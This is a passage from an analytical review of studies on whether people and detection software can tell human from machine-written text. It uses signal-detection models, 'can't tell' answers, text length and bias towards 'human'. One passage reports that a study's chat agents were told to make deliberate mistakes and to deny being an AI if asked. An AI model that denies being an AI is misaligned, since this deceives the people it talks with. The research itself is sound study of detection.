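For the LinkedIn posts, a d′ of 0.6 with cut-offs at 0.43 and 0.77 reproduces the six percentages to within about one point. The readers had some ability to tell the posts apart, and called altered posts AI about twice as often as untouched ones. Joos and colleagues describe them as near chance because their accuracy was 49%, but that figure counts every "don't know" as wrong. An ideal rater with a d′ of 0.6 who wanted to be 60% sure would decline to choose 48% of the time. So in both 2020 and 2026, people chose an answer far more often than their evidence justified.

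The uncertain band is about 0.34 wide for the posts, 0.44 for the chat teammates and roughly 0.2 for the news articles. The answer options may explain part of the difference. Yan's raters could choose only "Human", "AI" or "Not sure", while the news readers could express a weak suspicion by choosing "more likely written by a machine". The posts don't quite fit this explanation, because their scale also had mild answers. The three studies used different texts and different people, so comparing them can't settle the question.

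### What prompts the answer

Yan's team measured ten features of each teammate's side of the chat, including reply times, variety of vocabulary and the rate of negative words, and tried to predict from them who would get "Not sure" and who would get "Human". In random pairs of one "Not sure" and one "Human" case, the model picked out the "Not sure" case 50.0% of the time, the same as chance. The same features identified the AI in nearly all the mixed teams.

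One feature was weakly linked to "Not sure" answers. The odds of that answer were about 22% higher for each standard deviation increase in how "authentic" a teammate's language scored on a word-counting measure. But with ten features in the model, at least one link that strong would appear by chance about one time in five. So the doubt seems to have had little to do with how the teammate wrote, at least as far as these features capture it. Some of it may come from the raters themselves, a few of whom perhaps answered "Not sure" about everyone, but each participant judged only two teammates, too few to check.

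Although raters wrote about how difficult it was to tell, their explanations don't much clarify what "Not sure" meant. Software that grouped all the comments by meaning found a cluster of 38 that plainly admitted doubt, 33 of them from "Not sure" raters. Those 33 were only 13% of the 247 "Not sure" comments analysed. The largest number, 91, fell into a broad group about how human the teammate's answers seemed, together with hundreds of comments from raters who had made up their minds. Most "Not sure" comments were therefore not grouped as admissions of doubt, although a comment that combined doubt with description could have landed in either group.

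For the LinkedIn posts, the share of "don't know" answers did depend on the text. Joos and colleagues report the percentage of altered posts that readers called AI, both with and without the "don't know" answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of answers that were not "don't know". For posts altered by Claude, the figures are 48.9% and 54.5%, so about 10% of answers were "don't know". For posts altered by Gemma, they are 37.2% and 45.3%, so about 18% were. Readers recognised Claude's versions more often and were less often unsure about them.

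Fixed cut-offs can't explain why Gemma's posts drew more "don't know" answers than the other model's. The two sets of posts have a d′ of about 0.7 and 0.5, and the fitted "don't know" band holds about 13% of impressions at both values. Gemma's posts seem to have puzzled raters in a way that a single scale of suspicion can't represent. They also drew more "don't know" answers than the untouched posts, so a close resemblance to human writing can't be the whole reason. Conflicting clues could explain it, with some machine phrasing mixed into the original writer's voice. But Joos and colleagues used only six original posts, and the pattern might differ with another six.

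### How 200 texts got their labels

Ji and colleagues take their 94 "undecided" texts as evidence that sorting texts into human and machine no longer makes sense, because many could have come from either. Their figure of 47% is not directly comparable with the much lower rates found in other studies, because it was produced in a different way.

Three of the paper's co-authors, all computer science undergraduates, first labelled the texts independently and noted their confidence and reasons. Their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.14. All the authors then discussed the texts on which the three differed, without telling the three the right answers, and the three revised their labels. Kappa rose to 0.94. Any text that still had no consensus was labelled "undecided". The published results don't include the share of "undecided" labels in the independent round, the figure that would be comparable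 with the other studies.

A text could end up "undecided" because all three raters found it unclear, or because one was sure a human wrote it and another was sure a machine did. The kappa of 0.94 was calculated after the raters discussed the texts, so it mostly measures how well the discussion brought them to agreement.

The three students had barely agreed with one another beforehand, yet all 106 of their labels other than "can't tell" were correct. If each label had had a 95% chance of being right, a perfect score would come up less than once in 200 attempts. The two-cut-off model also makes the result look surprising. Even if up to 3% of machine texts would be called "human" in the long run, the percentages imply a d′ of at least 2.9 and an upper cut-off of at least 3.7. At that cut-off, the odds that a machine wrote the text are e^(2.9 × (3.7 − 1.45)), or roughly 700 to 1. Students who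 could tell texts apart that well would not have needed such high odds before answering "machine".

A likelier explanation is that the group moved doubtful texts to the middle of the scale during the discussion, leaving only the safe ones elsewhere. The group may also have picked up hints. The first author led the discussion and consulted other co-authors about borderline texts, and if any of them knew the answers, they could have unintentionally influenced the ratings.

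The instructions also steered annotators towards "undecided". Their only worked example was a plain, correct paragraph about electric fans, labelled "undecided" because it had no errors, no bias and simple logic. Annotators who followed this example would give the same label to tidy explanatory prose, which was what ChatGPT mostly produced. The published reasons follow the example closely. For a ChatGPT paragraph on whether sweating causes colds, a piece of advice about leaving one's comfort zone, and the conclusion of a paper on image recognition, the annotators first noted the absence of spelling and grammar mistakes, then chose "undecided".

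*I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025), a study of how well language models detect machine-written text, uses the same three labels and defines "Undecided" in line with this reading. Its annotators checked labels that a model had already assigned, and they were told that "Undecided" applies when a text has too few distinguishing features. Under this definition, the label describes the text and can be correct or incorrect, whereas "I don't know" on OpenAI's form described the reader.

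Some evidence suggests that Ji's middle group was a real one. A standard measure of how unpredictable a text's wording is to a language model averaged 53 for the texts labelled "human", 34 for "undecided" and 22 for "machine". The 15 human texts in the middle group raise its average, but even if they were as unpredictable as the other human texts, the 79 machine texts would still average about 31. These were less typical of machine writing than the 21 that the annotators correctly identified. Still, three detection programs, GPTZero, Sapling and Binoculars, classified most of the "undecided" texts as machine-written, so the texts contained usable clues.

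### When an uncertain answer points to the source

Suppose half of all texts come from machines. The probability that a text rated "can't tell" is one of them is the "can't tell" rate for machine texts divided by the sum of the rates for machine and human texts. For the chat teammates, that is 16.1/(16.1 + 16.6), or 49%, so the answer gives almost no information about the source. The probability is 58% for the LinkedIn posts and 84% for Ji's texts.

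Raters answered "don't know" in 14.2% of their answers about altered LinkedIn posts and 10.3% of those about unaltered ones, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. The raw counts make the difference look larger because 91 of the 113 "don't know" answers (81%) were about altered posts, but three quarters of the posts were altered.

In the two-cut-off model, an uncertain answer is evidence about a text's source only if raters have some ability to tell human from machine texts and their uncertain band is off centre. Yan's raters had a d′ of about 0.1, so the two curves nearly coincide and any band contains almost equal shares of the human and machine texts. The LinkedIn readers had a d′ of 0.6 and leaned toward "human", so their band lay on the machine side of the midpoint, where the curve for altered posts is higher. The model predicts "don't know" for about 13.5% of altered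 posts and 11.3% of untouched ones. The observed difference is in the same direction but about twice as large.

Ji's annotators are the extreme case because their clues helped them identify human texts but rarely machine ones. Typing errors, slang and odd punctuation convinced them that a human had written 85 of the 100 human texts. Little convinced them that a machine had written a text, since careful people also write fluently and correctly, so they marked many machine texts "undecided". Counting "undecided" as "machine" would have classified 185 of the 200 texts correctly, or 92.5%, slightly better than the 91% that Sapling scored on similar material.

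Clean prose was a clue in Ji's study because the team had mostly let ChatGPT write in its usual manner. When they asked it for a beginner's English with spelling mistakes, it complied. Yan's agents were instructed to make small mistakes in about 30% of their messages, to write informally and briefly, and to deny being an AI if anyone asked. Clean prose was therefore no longer a sign of AI, and a rater who found nothing suspicious in a teammate's messages could not tell from that whether the teammate was human.

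## How much does the length of a text matter?

Sometimes a rater finds nothing suspicious in a text because it is so short. A person or a machine could equally well have written "Thanks, see you on Friday", and even the most skilled rater could not tell which. How well a perfect rater could do on texts of a given length depends on how much the human and machine texts of that length differ, which is usually measured by total variation distance (TV).

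### The best possible accuracy

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) explains total variation distance (TV) by imagining two lotteries, one for human writers and one for the machine, that each give every possible text some probability.

| Note | Probability if a human writes | Probability if the machine writes | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks!" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Thank you so much." | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
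| "Many thanks." | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Suppose also that half the notes come from each source and that the rater knows all these probabilities. The best policy is to name whichever source is more likely to produce the note. The rater then makes a mistake only when the less likely source wrote it, and for each note the chance of that is half the smaller probability. The mistakes add up to half of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 35%. The sum, 0.7, is the overlap between the lotteries, and TV is the remainder, 0.3. The best possible accuracy is therefore

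1 − (1 − TV)/2 = 1/2 + TV/2,

which is 65% here. If TV is 0, the lotteries are identical and even a perfect rater can only guess. If TV is 1, no text can come from both sources and a perfect rater is always right.

TV cannot shrink as the rater sees more of a text, because the rater can always ignore the extra words. Schnell notes that it need not grow. If people and machines all sign off with "Best wishes", reading the sign-off doesn't help the rater tell them apart. Schnell also points out that human writing has no single distribution, so TV may be large for recipes and small for poems of the same length.

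To see how evidence builds up, suppose that a certain phrase appears in 60% of machine sentences and 40% of human ones, independently of the other sentences. A rater who sees one sentence and answers "machine" if it contains the phrase and "human" if it doesn't is right 60% of the time. With four sentences, the best policy is to answer "machine" if three or four contain the phrase, "human" if one or none does, and to guess if two do. In a machine text, three or four sentences contain the phrase with probability 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.475, and two do with probability 6 × 0.6² × 0.4² = 0.346. Half the guesses are right, so the accuracy is 0.475 + 0.173, or about 65%. It is the same for human texts.

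| Sentences read | Best possible accuracy | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.30 |
| 16 | 79% | 0.57 |

The second sentence doesn't help the rater. It either points to the same answer as the first, which leaves the rater's answer unchanged, or points to the other, which leaves the evidence evenly balanced.

If the clues vary in strength, the two-curve model applies. Adding up the impressions from n independent sentences multiplies the distance between the curves by n but their spread by only √n, so d′ grows with the square root of the length. A rater with a d′ of 0.5 after one sentence would have a d′ of 1 after four and 2 after sixteen. At these three lengths, the ideal rater who takes a side only when 60% sure would answer "can't tell" about 57%, 28% and 10% of the time. By the same rule, if a better language model halves the difference between its sentences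 and human ones, a rater needs four times as much text to do equally well.

At least one detection program comes close to this pattern. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested Binoculars on passages of different lengths from Wikipedia, news and product reviews. As length increased from 50 to 200 tokens, the hit rate rose from 21.6% to 59.1% and the false-alarm rate from 4.9% to 6.8%. If the score curves for human and machine text are equally wide, those rates imply that d′ nearly doubled, from 0.87 to 1.72, with four times the text.

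A writer who is formal in one sentence will probably be formal in the next, though, so the second sentence adds less evidence than an independent one would. In a simulation by Janga and Zhan, when neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.3, 100 tokens provided only as much evidence as about 54 independent ones. But some clues, such as contradictions and drifting off topic, take several sentences to appear.

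### From 16 tokens to 192

All of this concerns an ideal rater, but Ippolito and colleagues measured how much real people gain from more text. They used 150 fragments of human web text and 150 by GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's, with fifty for each of three decoding strategies. Raters first saw 16 tokens, about a dozen words, and chose one of the four answers from "definitely human" to "definitely machine". The fragment then doubled in length and they answered again, and so on up to 192 tokens, or roughly 140 words. They could change their minds at each step, and they learned the right answer at the end.

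In this design, the same person judges the same text at every length, so differences between texts or people can't explain the results. But the design may understate how much length helps if people who have already answered "human" three times are slow to change their answer.

The crowd workers gained almost nothing from the extra text. The university students reached 71.4% accuracy at full length. Their "definitely" votes were split almost evenly, with 52.1% for "human", while the crowd workers' leaned strongly to one side.

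Carelessness explains only part of the difference between the groups. One question in ten contained an instruction to choose a particular answer, which crowd workers followed 83% of the time and students 91.8%. If a third of the crowd workers' answers were coin tosses, that would account for all their failures on these questions. If the rest were as accurate as the students' answers, the crowd workers would still have been right about 64% of the time.

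Among the students, "possibly human" was by far the most common answer after 16 tokens, so most mistakes on short fragments were machine texts that students took for human. As the fragments grew, students moved towards the "definitely" answers, though many were still unsure at 192 tokens. By then, the two kinds of mistake were more nearly balanced. Students also needed more text to settle on "machine" than on "human". In the two-curve model, they began with a cut-off far to the machine side. This would be reasonable for people who expect most writing to be human, but GPT-2 wrote half of these fragments.

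The median student was right 74% of the time, and the paper reports that its best raters scored 85% or higher. Six students passed that mark, but none judged more than 14 fragments, and a score based on so few can easily be due to luck. The ten students who judged at least 26 fragments had the same short training, but their accuracy still ranged widely, from 58% to just under 85%.

Most of the clues the students used take a few sentences to appear. They correctly identified one GPT-2 text that drifted between topics and placed Atlanta in "the nation's capital". The human-written fragments they mistook for machine text often contained leftover formatting from the web page.

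Software uses different clues than people do. Ippolito and colleagues trained BERT, a Google language model, to tell human writing from GPT-2's, using about 400,000 texts for each decoding strategy. The table compares BERT's accuracy with the students' on 192-token fragments, where GPT-2 started from one human-written token.

| GPT-2 chose each token from | Students | Software |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 most likely tokens | 64% | 88% |
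| The most likely tokens that together hold 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% |
| All tokens | 71% | 79% |

Each of the students' figures includes fewer than 90 judgements of machine texts, so the six-point gap between the last two rows could easily be chance. The paper treats those texts as equally hard for people. The software's 24-point lead on the 40-token texts is clearer and comes from their narrow vocabulary. The 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of these texts, whereas it takes at least 1,100 to make up that share of human writing.

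The amount of text the software needs also depends on how strong the clues are. When GPT-2 started without a human token and chose only from the 40 most likely tokens, the software was right about 90% of the time after reading just two tokens. The first token of such a text is always one of the same 40, and few human texts begin with one of those. When GPT-2 started from a single human token, accuracy at this length fell to about 65%. For the two less restricted strategies, without a human token, accuracy started at about 55% and reached 81% only at full length.

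### Where the machine takes over

Another way to study length is to ask how much machine text a reader accepts before noticing it. *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) introduces a website game for this, Real or Fake Text. The player sees a passage of up to ten sentences, one at a time. The first is always human, and at some point a language model takes over and writes the rest. After each sentence the player decides whether a human or a machine wrote it. The round ends when the player answers "machine", and the game then shows where the switch happened. Players earn five points for choosing the first machine sentence, one point less for each sentence they are late, and nothing if they choose a human sentence.

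In a pilot with 200 crowd workers, about a quarter failed an attention check. The others found the exact boundary between human and machine text 15.8% of the time and guessed two sentences late on average. Dugan and colleagues infer that the models of the time could typically fool people for only one or two sentences. But the same average could also result if some people spotted the switch at once and others missed it for most of the passage.

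The main study, *Real or Fake Text?*, recruited 241 students from artificial intelligence courses to play a game in which they guessed where a passage changed from human to machine writing. The passages came from news articles, stories, recipes and presidential speeches, and about one in ten was human throughout. After the researchers removed suspicious runs of identical guesses, 21,646 judgements remained. Players identified the correct boundary 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points, compared with 10% and 1.31 points for random guessing. When a passage contained any machine text, they picked a machine sentence 72.3% of the time.

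The students averaged 2.08 out of 5 points, but 5 is not a realistic target. In some rounds, the passage switched to a completely different news article instead of a machine's continuation. The researchers expected this break to be trivial to spot, but players averaged only 2.75 points on these rounds. The students' average was therefore about halfway between the score from guessing and 2.75.

The reasons players gave fit the idea that readers need more text to spot some clues. Players scored about 2.5 points on average when they chose a sentence because it was irrelevant to the text before it, contradicted an earlier sentence or defied common sense. They scored 1.78 when they blamed bad grammar, which a reader can check in a single sentence. Recipes were easier than stories or news, perhaps because the ingredients came first, so a reader could notice if a later step called for cream that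 wasn't on the list.

Some students received a guide to the typical errors of language models and earned course credit based on their scores. They improved as they played more rounds, whereas students who got fixed credit and only basic instructions did not. The groups differed in both instructions and incentive, so the study can't show which one mattered. Across all players, however, having read the guide predicted a high score better than any other answer in the exit survey.

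Larger models made the game harder, at least up to a point. On stories, players averaged 2.26 points against the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and 1.65 against the largest, with 1.5 billion. The researchers then ran a second round with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and found no reliable difference from the largest GPT-2. Players averaged fewer points against GPT-3 than against GPT-2 on stories (1.41 and 1.61) but more on recipes (1.60 and 1.36).

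The paper's main explanation is that players see one sentence at a time, which gives them less context than a whole passage would. The players in the second round also seem to have been weaker or less careful. Against the largest GPT-2, with the same decoding strategy, the average score on recipes was 2.00 in the first round and 1.36 in the second. A score of 1.36 is hardly better than guessing, so a stronger model could not lower it much further.

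### Haiku, tweets and chat messages

In studies from 2025 and 2026, readers judging whether very short texts were machine-generated did no better than chance in some cases and were right about two thirds of the time in others. A haiku has only 17 sound units. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) mixed 72 Japanese haiku by six models with 12 from online contests and showed them to 144 students at Japanese universities. The students were right about 50% of the time on haiku by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and StableLM-7B, and 59% to 67% of the time on haiku by three other small models.

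StableLM-7B is a small model too, so model strength alone doesn't explain the order. The researchers kept only haiku with the correct metre and a word for the season, which may have helped the weaker models. Results also varied a lot between poems. The students tended to credit poems they found fluent and poetic to a human, but this didn't make them more accurate.

In *When Detection Fails*, 250 crowd workers judged whether tweets about controversial topics such as abortion and Brexit were machine-generated. They were right 61.2% of the time when the machine tweets came from the standard GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and 53.9% of the time when they came from a version the researchers had trained further on 2,000 real tweets. A program that the researchers trained on tweets of each kind was right 99.9% and 71.6% of the time, respectively.

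No reader or program can have an accuracy above 1/2 + TV/2, so the program's accuracy gives a minimum for TV. For the standard model's tweets, TV is at least 2 × 0.999 − 1, or about 0.998, so the human and machine tweets were almost completely different even though each was only a sentence or two long. Standard GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis. The tweets therefore contained plenty of evidence, and readers had trouble because they didn't know the clues or didn't use them. For the retrained model, the program's accuracy shows only that TV is at least 0.43, so some of the readers' difficulty may come from a real shortage of evidence.

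Laubrock found a similar contrast between the information in a text and how well a judge uses it, with language models as the judges. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity could separate human from AI-written German chat messages, cut to 25 words, with a median d′ of 1.35, or about 75% accuracy. The median d′ was 2.66 (about 91%) for newspaper segments and 3.70 (about 97%) for textbook summaries. Length probably explains part of the difference, but the three sets also differ in genre.

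People also don't always do better with more text. Readers of GPT-3's news articles were right 52% of the time at both 200 and 500 words. The best possible accuracy, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, can only stay level or rise with length, but a reader who looks for the wrong clues in a short text may look for them in a long one too.

Detection software also has difficulty with short texts, although the best programs now do much better than people. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the commercial program Pangram still made few mistakes on passages under 50 words, while GPTZero and OriginalityAI were unsuitable for texts that short. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest language models now match Pangram without special training,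 but its test documents averaged 751 words.

Detection programs can also be set to give no verdict. Janga and Zhan propose a rule that makes a program report "not enough text" when the share of machine texts it catches at a given length falls below a chosen minimum. With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, Binoculars caught 10.5% of machine texts at 10 tokens and 59.1% at 200. With a minimum of 50%, it would therefore give a verdict only at 200 tokens, and with a minimum of 80%, it would give none at any length they tested. The rule depends only on length, so the program would report "not enough text" even for a ten-token text whose source would be obvious to any reader.

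## What happens when raters must choose a side?

A detection program can report "not enough text", but a rater with a forced-choice form has to pick a side even when nothing in the text favours either one. Doubtful answers then look the same as confident ones. Some raters guess at random, which pulls their accuracy towards 50% but has no other visible effect. Others choose whichever answer seems the safer assumption, which was "human" for the crowd workers in the best-known study of this problem.

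### Two thirds "human"

In that 2021 study, Clark and colleagues collected 3,900 judgements on the four-point scale. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 three human-written examples and then an opening to continue, such as the title and ingredients of a recipe. Each worker saw human texts mixed with texts from only one of the models. Both models are long out of date, so the accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the way the workers handled their doubt is still instructive.

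| | GPT-2 and human texts | GPT-3 and human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Hit rate | 48% | 36% |
| False-alarm rate | 32% | 35% |
| Share of "human" answers | 60% | 65% |
| Share of "definitely" answers | 51% | 50% |

(All rows except accuracy are averages over stories, news and recipes. The false-alarm rate follows from the other figures, because half the texts were machine-written.)

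Accuracy fell most on stories, from 62% to 48%. When the machine texts came from GPT-3, the workers were guessing, and nearly two thirds of their guesses were "human". The share of "human" answers rose by five points between the models, entirely because of the machine texts, of which the workers took 52% for human with GPT-2 and 64% with GPT-3. They had not become more trusting in general, since they called 68% of the human texts "human" in the GPT-2 experiments and 65% in the GPT-3 experiments. In the two-curve model, d′ fell from 0.42 to 0.03, while the cut-off for "machine" hardly moved, from 0.47 to 0.39 standard deviations above the average human text.

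The four-point scale let raters express doubt by answering "possibly", but workers did so no more often with GPT-3 than with GPT-2. About half their answers were "definitely" for both models, although they had some ability to recognise GPT-2's text and none to recognise GPT-3's. A few admitted in their comments that they couldn't tell, like the worker who wrote, "I have no idea if a human wrote anything these days." Most gave reasons. When Clark's team sorted the reasons in 150 comments from the GPT-3 experiments, 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. Workers often cited the same feature, such as formality, spelling mistakes or clarity, as evidence for opposite answers.

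### Why doubt turned into "human"

The other 28% of the reasons were beliefs about what machines can do, and most of them underestimated machines. One worker thought a person had written a text because it "talked about love which robots know nothing about". Another chose human because an article quoted somebody, and the worker didn't believe an AI could conduct interviews yet. A third was convinced by a missing Oxford comma, believing a computer wouldn't have left it out. Readers who think like this attribute a text to a machine only if it is quite strange, so they label any text they are unsure about as human.

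In the model, even a small misjudgement of this kind can produce the lean. Suppose a rater expects machine texts to stand out with a d′ of 0.78. The sensible cut-off is halfway between the curves, at 0.39, and the rater expects to be right Φ(0.39) = 65% of the time. If the machine's texts are no different from human ones, the rater will call 65% of all texts "human", as Clark's workers did with GPT-3.

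A belief about how common machine writing is would have the same effect. In 2021, nearly everything these workers had ever read was by people, and the basic instructions left out the fact that half the texts were machine-generated. For a rater who believes the odds favour a human author, the best cut-off is d′/2 + ln(odds)/d′. With an expected d′ of 0.5, odds of about 52 to 48 would put it at 0.39. "Human" is a natural default for readers, but a two-thirds share of "human" answers doesn't require a strong conviction that writing comes from people, because a slight expectation decides most of the doubtful cases when the evidence is weak.

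Clark's team then tried training workers, using 1,170 new people and the same human and GPT-3 texts. One group got written advice to look for repetition and false statements and not to rely on grammar or style. Another judged three practice texts, seeing the right answer and a short explanation after each. A third did the same with pairs of texts, one human and one by GPT-3.

| Training | Accuracy | "Human" answers | "Definitely" answers |
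|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Written advice | 52% | 63% | 49% |
| Three practice texts | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Three practice pairs | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, and only when the results for all three kinds of text were combined. Practice reduced the lean towards "human" much more than it raised accuracy. Workers who practised on pairs divided their answers almost evenly between "human" and "machine", but were right just three points more often than workers with no training. Practice seems to have taught people that machines can write well, which removed their reason for defaulting to "human", without teaching them much about which texts the machine had written. Those who practised on single texts also became much more confident, though their accuracy rose by only five points.

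### Does the lean survive in 2025 and 2026?

Readers now have good reason to expect machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites research that found AI text in more than half of new book releases by late 2025. To learn whether readers suspect AI authorship without being asked about it, Dibia examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. GPT-5.2 scored how strongly each reviewer suspected an AI author, and Dibia counted the reviews that scored 5 or more out of 10.

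By this measure, 4.4% of the reviews voiced suspicion. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and about 3% for everything else, though every category had some, including gardening at 5.7%. Sometimes several reviewers of the same book independently cited hard evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Other reviewers expressed what Dibia calls ambient suspicion, using "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. A human author who writes dull prose can now attract that complaint, whereas Clark's workers in 2021 mostly took mere competence as proof that a person had written the text.

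These reviews can't establish how often readers are wrong, because Dibia doesn't know who wrote the books. They were also written by unhappy customers and taken from the reviews that other shoppers found most helpful. Even so, about 97% of the critical reviews outside the generative AI category didn't mention a suspicion that AI wrote the book. Some of those reviewers may still have wondered, but these figures don't suggest that machine authorship has become most people's first thought.

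Studies that asked people directly had more mixed results. The table leaves out neutral and "mixture" answers. Its last column weights human and machine texts equally, so a rater with no bias toward either answer would be at about 50%.

| Raters | Human texts called "human" | Machine texts called "human" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, GPT-3 (2021) | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Chat teammates (2026) | 67% | 62% | 65% |
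| Readers of LinkedIn posts (2026) | 75% | 50% | 62% |
| Readers of answers to eye questions (2025) | 96% | 30% | 63% |
| University lecturers (2025) | 64% | 43% | 54% |
| Specialists reading journal introductions (2025) | 28% | 77% | 52% |

When they took a side, the chat teammates in Yan's study and the LinkedIn readers in Joos and colleagues' study favoured "human" almost exactly as much as the crowd workers of 2021 had. Participants in neither study knew that AI might be involved when they first saw the texts or met the teammates, which probably helped preserve the old tendency to answer "human".

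The eye questions come from *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* (2025), whose readers could tell the sources apart quite well, with 83.1% of their answers correct and a d′ of about 2.3. But in 48 of their 54 mistakes they took a chatbot's answer for a person's, so the lean towards answering "human" doesn't depend on ignorance of what machines sound like. Ramos includes a translation study with an even lower hit rate, in which twenty university instructors recognised machine translations from English into Arabic 28% of the time. Without their false-alarm rate, though, we can't tell a strong lean towards "human" from mistaken ideas about what a machine translation looks like.

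In the bottom two rows, the lean towards "human" nearly disappears. The lecturers, also from Ramos's review, read academic excerpts. The specialists are the five who sorted introductions for Cheng and colleagues. Excluding texts they called mixtures, they gave 31 definite labels to purely human or purely machine texts, 15 "human" and 16 "AI". Thirteen of the 16 "AI" labels went to texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. People who judge academic writing may have come to expect AI in it, and so may no longer choose "human" when unsure. That is a guess from two small studies, and 31 labels from five readers are too few to support much.

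The lean toward "human" is still common in 2026, and it seems to depend more on the setting than on the year. Accuracy alone would not show this lean. Cheng's specialists mistook most of the human authors they labelled for machines, and the chat teammates mistook most of the machines for humans, yet both groups' accuracy was close to chance.

### Skeptics and Believers

Opposite leans can also exist within one study. *Can Humans Tell?*, the slider study by Loth and colleagues, had readers rate each news fragment on two sliders, one for its source and one running from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". Six models wrote the fragments, from GPT-4 down to small open models. The average source rating for each model was between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 is the middle of the slider, so on average these readers had no lean.

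The overall average may combine two kinds of reader. Loth's team used a program to sort people into two groups by each person's average ratings. "Skeptics" gave low ratings whatever the source, and "Believers" gave high ones. If both groups are real, unsure readers choose "machine" or "human" depending on temperament, and the two tendencies cancel out in the overall average.

The evidence for two distinct groups is modest. A program told to find two groups will always find them, even when people differ only by degrees, and the groups here scored 0.41 on a measure of separation where 1 means completely distinct. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an earlier analysis of 918 judgements from the same platform, described three profiles. People in the extra one, "variable judges", rated inconsistently, perhaps because they were unsure and the form gave them no way to say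 so.

A bigger weakness is that about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so a Skeptic would nearly always be right and the data can't separate suspicion from skill. If people saw the fragments in those proportions, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human texts. In that case, the finding that readers rated human and machine texts alike rests on too few cases to rule out a difference of a third of a standard deviation. The published counts are also inconsistent. The paper reports 2,318 judgements, but it also says that 1,054 people each judged at least five fragments, which would make at least 5,270.

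In the study, readers improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and got worse after about 30, when they increasingly answered "fake". *Eroding the Truth-Default* reports that their ability to judge the source stayed fairly stable over long sessions, while their judgement of truthfulness deteriorated. Tired readers defaulted to distrusting the news rather than suspecting that a machine wrote it. Three quarters of the participants stopped at 22 fragments or fewer, so this pattern comes from an unusually persistent minority.

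*A moral Turing test* (2026) used longer sessions, in which 230 people each judged 45 or 46 moral opinions. For each opinion, they chose "human" or "AI" and then said whether they agreed with it. If these raters also began to tire after about 30 items, about a third of the answers came from tired people who had no way to say they were unsure.

### Showing two texts instead of one

Researchers can keep unsure raters from defaulting to "human" by showing them a human text and a machine text together and asking which is which. Raters then can't call both texts human. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains that people who judge one item at a time may favour one answer, especially when the task is difficult, whereas people who choose between two items may favour the item in a particular position, such as the first one they see.

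A preference for one position does less harm. If the machine's text comes first in half the pairs, a rater who picks the first text whenever in doubt will be right in half of the doubtful cases and favour neither source. People don't seem to have much of a position preference anyway. Zhao and colleagues' human raters showed no reliable preference for either position when comparing people's answers with GPT-4's. As a rater, GPT-4 chose the first answer far too often, while GPT-5 was much more balanced.

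Asking raters to pick the machine-written text from a pair has two drawbacks. The researcher needs a matching human text for every machine one, and the rater knows that exactly one of the two is machine-written. Someone reading a single product review at home has no second text to compare it with and no assurance that a machine was involved, so paired tests can't show whether that reader would become suspicious.

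### The case against offering "can't tell"

When raters judge single texts, the obvious way to reveal hidden doubt is to add a "can't tell" option. Survey researchers have argued for decades over whether to add a similar option to opinion polls. Some expect a "no opinion" option to reduce the pressure on people without an opinion to invent one. Others expect it to encourage people who have an opinion, or could form one with a little thought, to skip the effort of answering.

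Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, compared these views using nine experiments in three household surveys. People with the least education were the most attracted to the "no opinion" option, as expected if it appeals to those who find the question hard work. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) summarises the result as fewer usable answers, and so less statistical power, with no gain in quality. It says survey researchers have since treated this as settled. It accepts that some people do avoid the effort of answering on some issues, but argues that the question deserves another look.

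The argument carries over to authorship, with one helpful difference. An opinion has no right answer, so nobody can check whether the people who ticked "no opinion" had one. A text does have an author, and the two-curve model gives an idea of how much a study loses by letting people pass. Take the rater with a d′ of 1 whose uncertain band runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and who passes on 21% of the texts. If the form forced this rater to choose, with a cut-off in the middle of the band, the share of right answers among those doubtful machine texts would be

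(Φ(−0.2) − Φ(−0.5)) / (Φ(−0.2) − Φ(−0.8)) = 0.112/0.209 = 54%,

and the same for the human texts. In a study with 1,000 judgements, forcing the 210 or so doubtful ones would add about eight right answers beyond what coin tosses would give. That is a small loss.

The loss is larger for raters who could have judged the text but didn't try. The same rater, reading properly and choosing every time, would be right 69% of the time, so each text skipped out of laziness loses an answer with that accuracy. I don't know how often this happens with short texts, but OpenAI's test of GPT-3 gives a rough upper limit for easy ones. Only 3.6% of answers were "I don't know" when the articles came from the deliberately bad model, whose faults most people noticed. Raters may give up more often when the texts are hard.

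Removing the "can't tell" option doesn't make raters read the texts. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, which used a forced-choice form, 29% of judgements were made within two seconds of raters being allowed to answer. Offering "can't tell" collects at least some careless answers in one place, whereas a forced choice mixes them with everyone else's.

### The case for offering it

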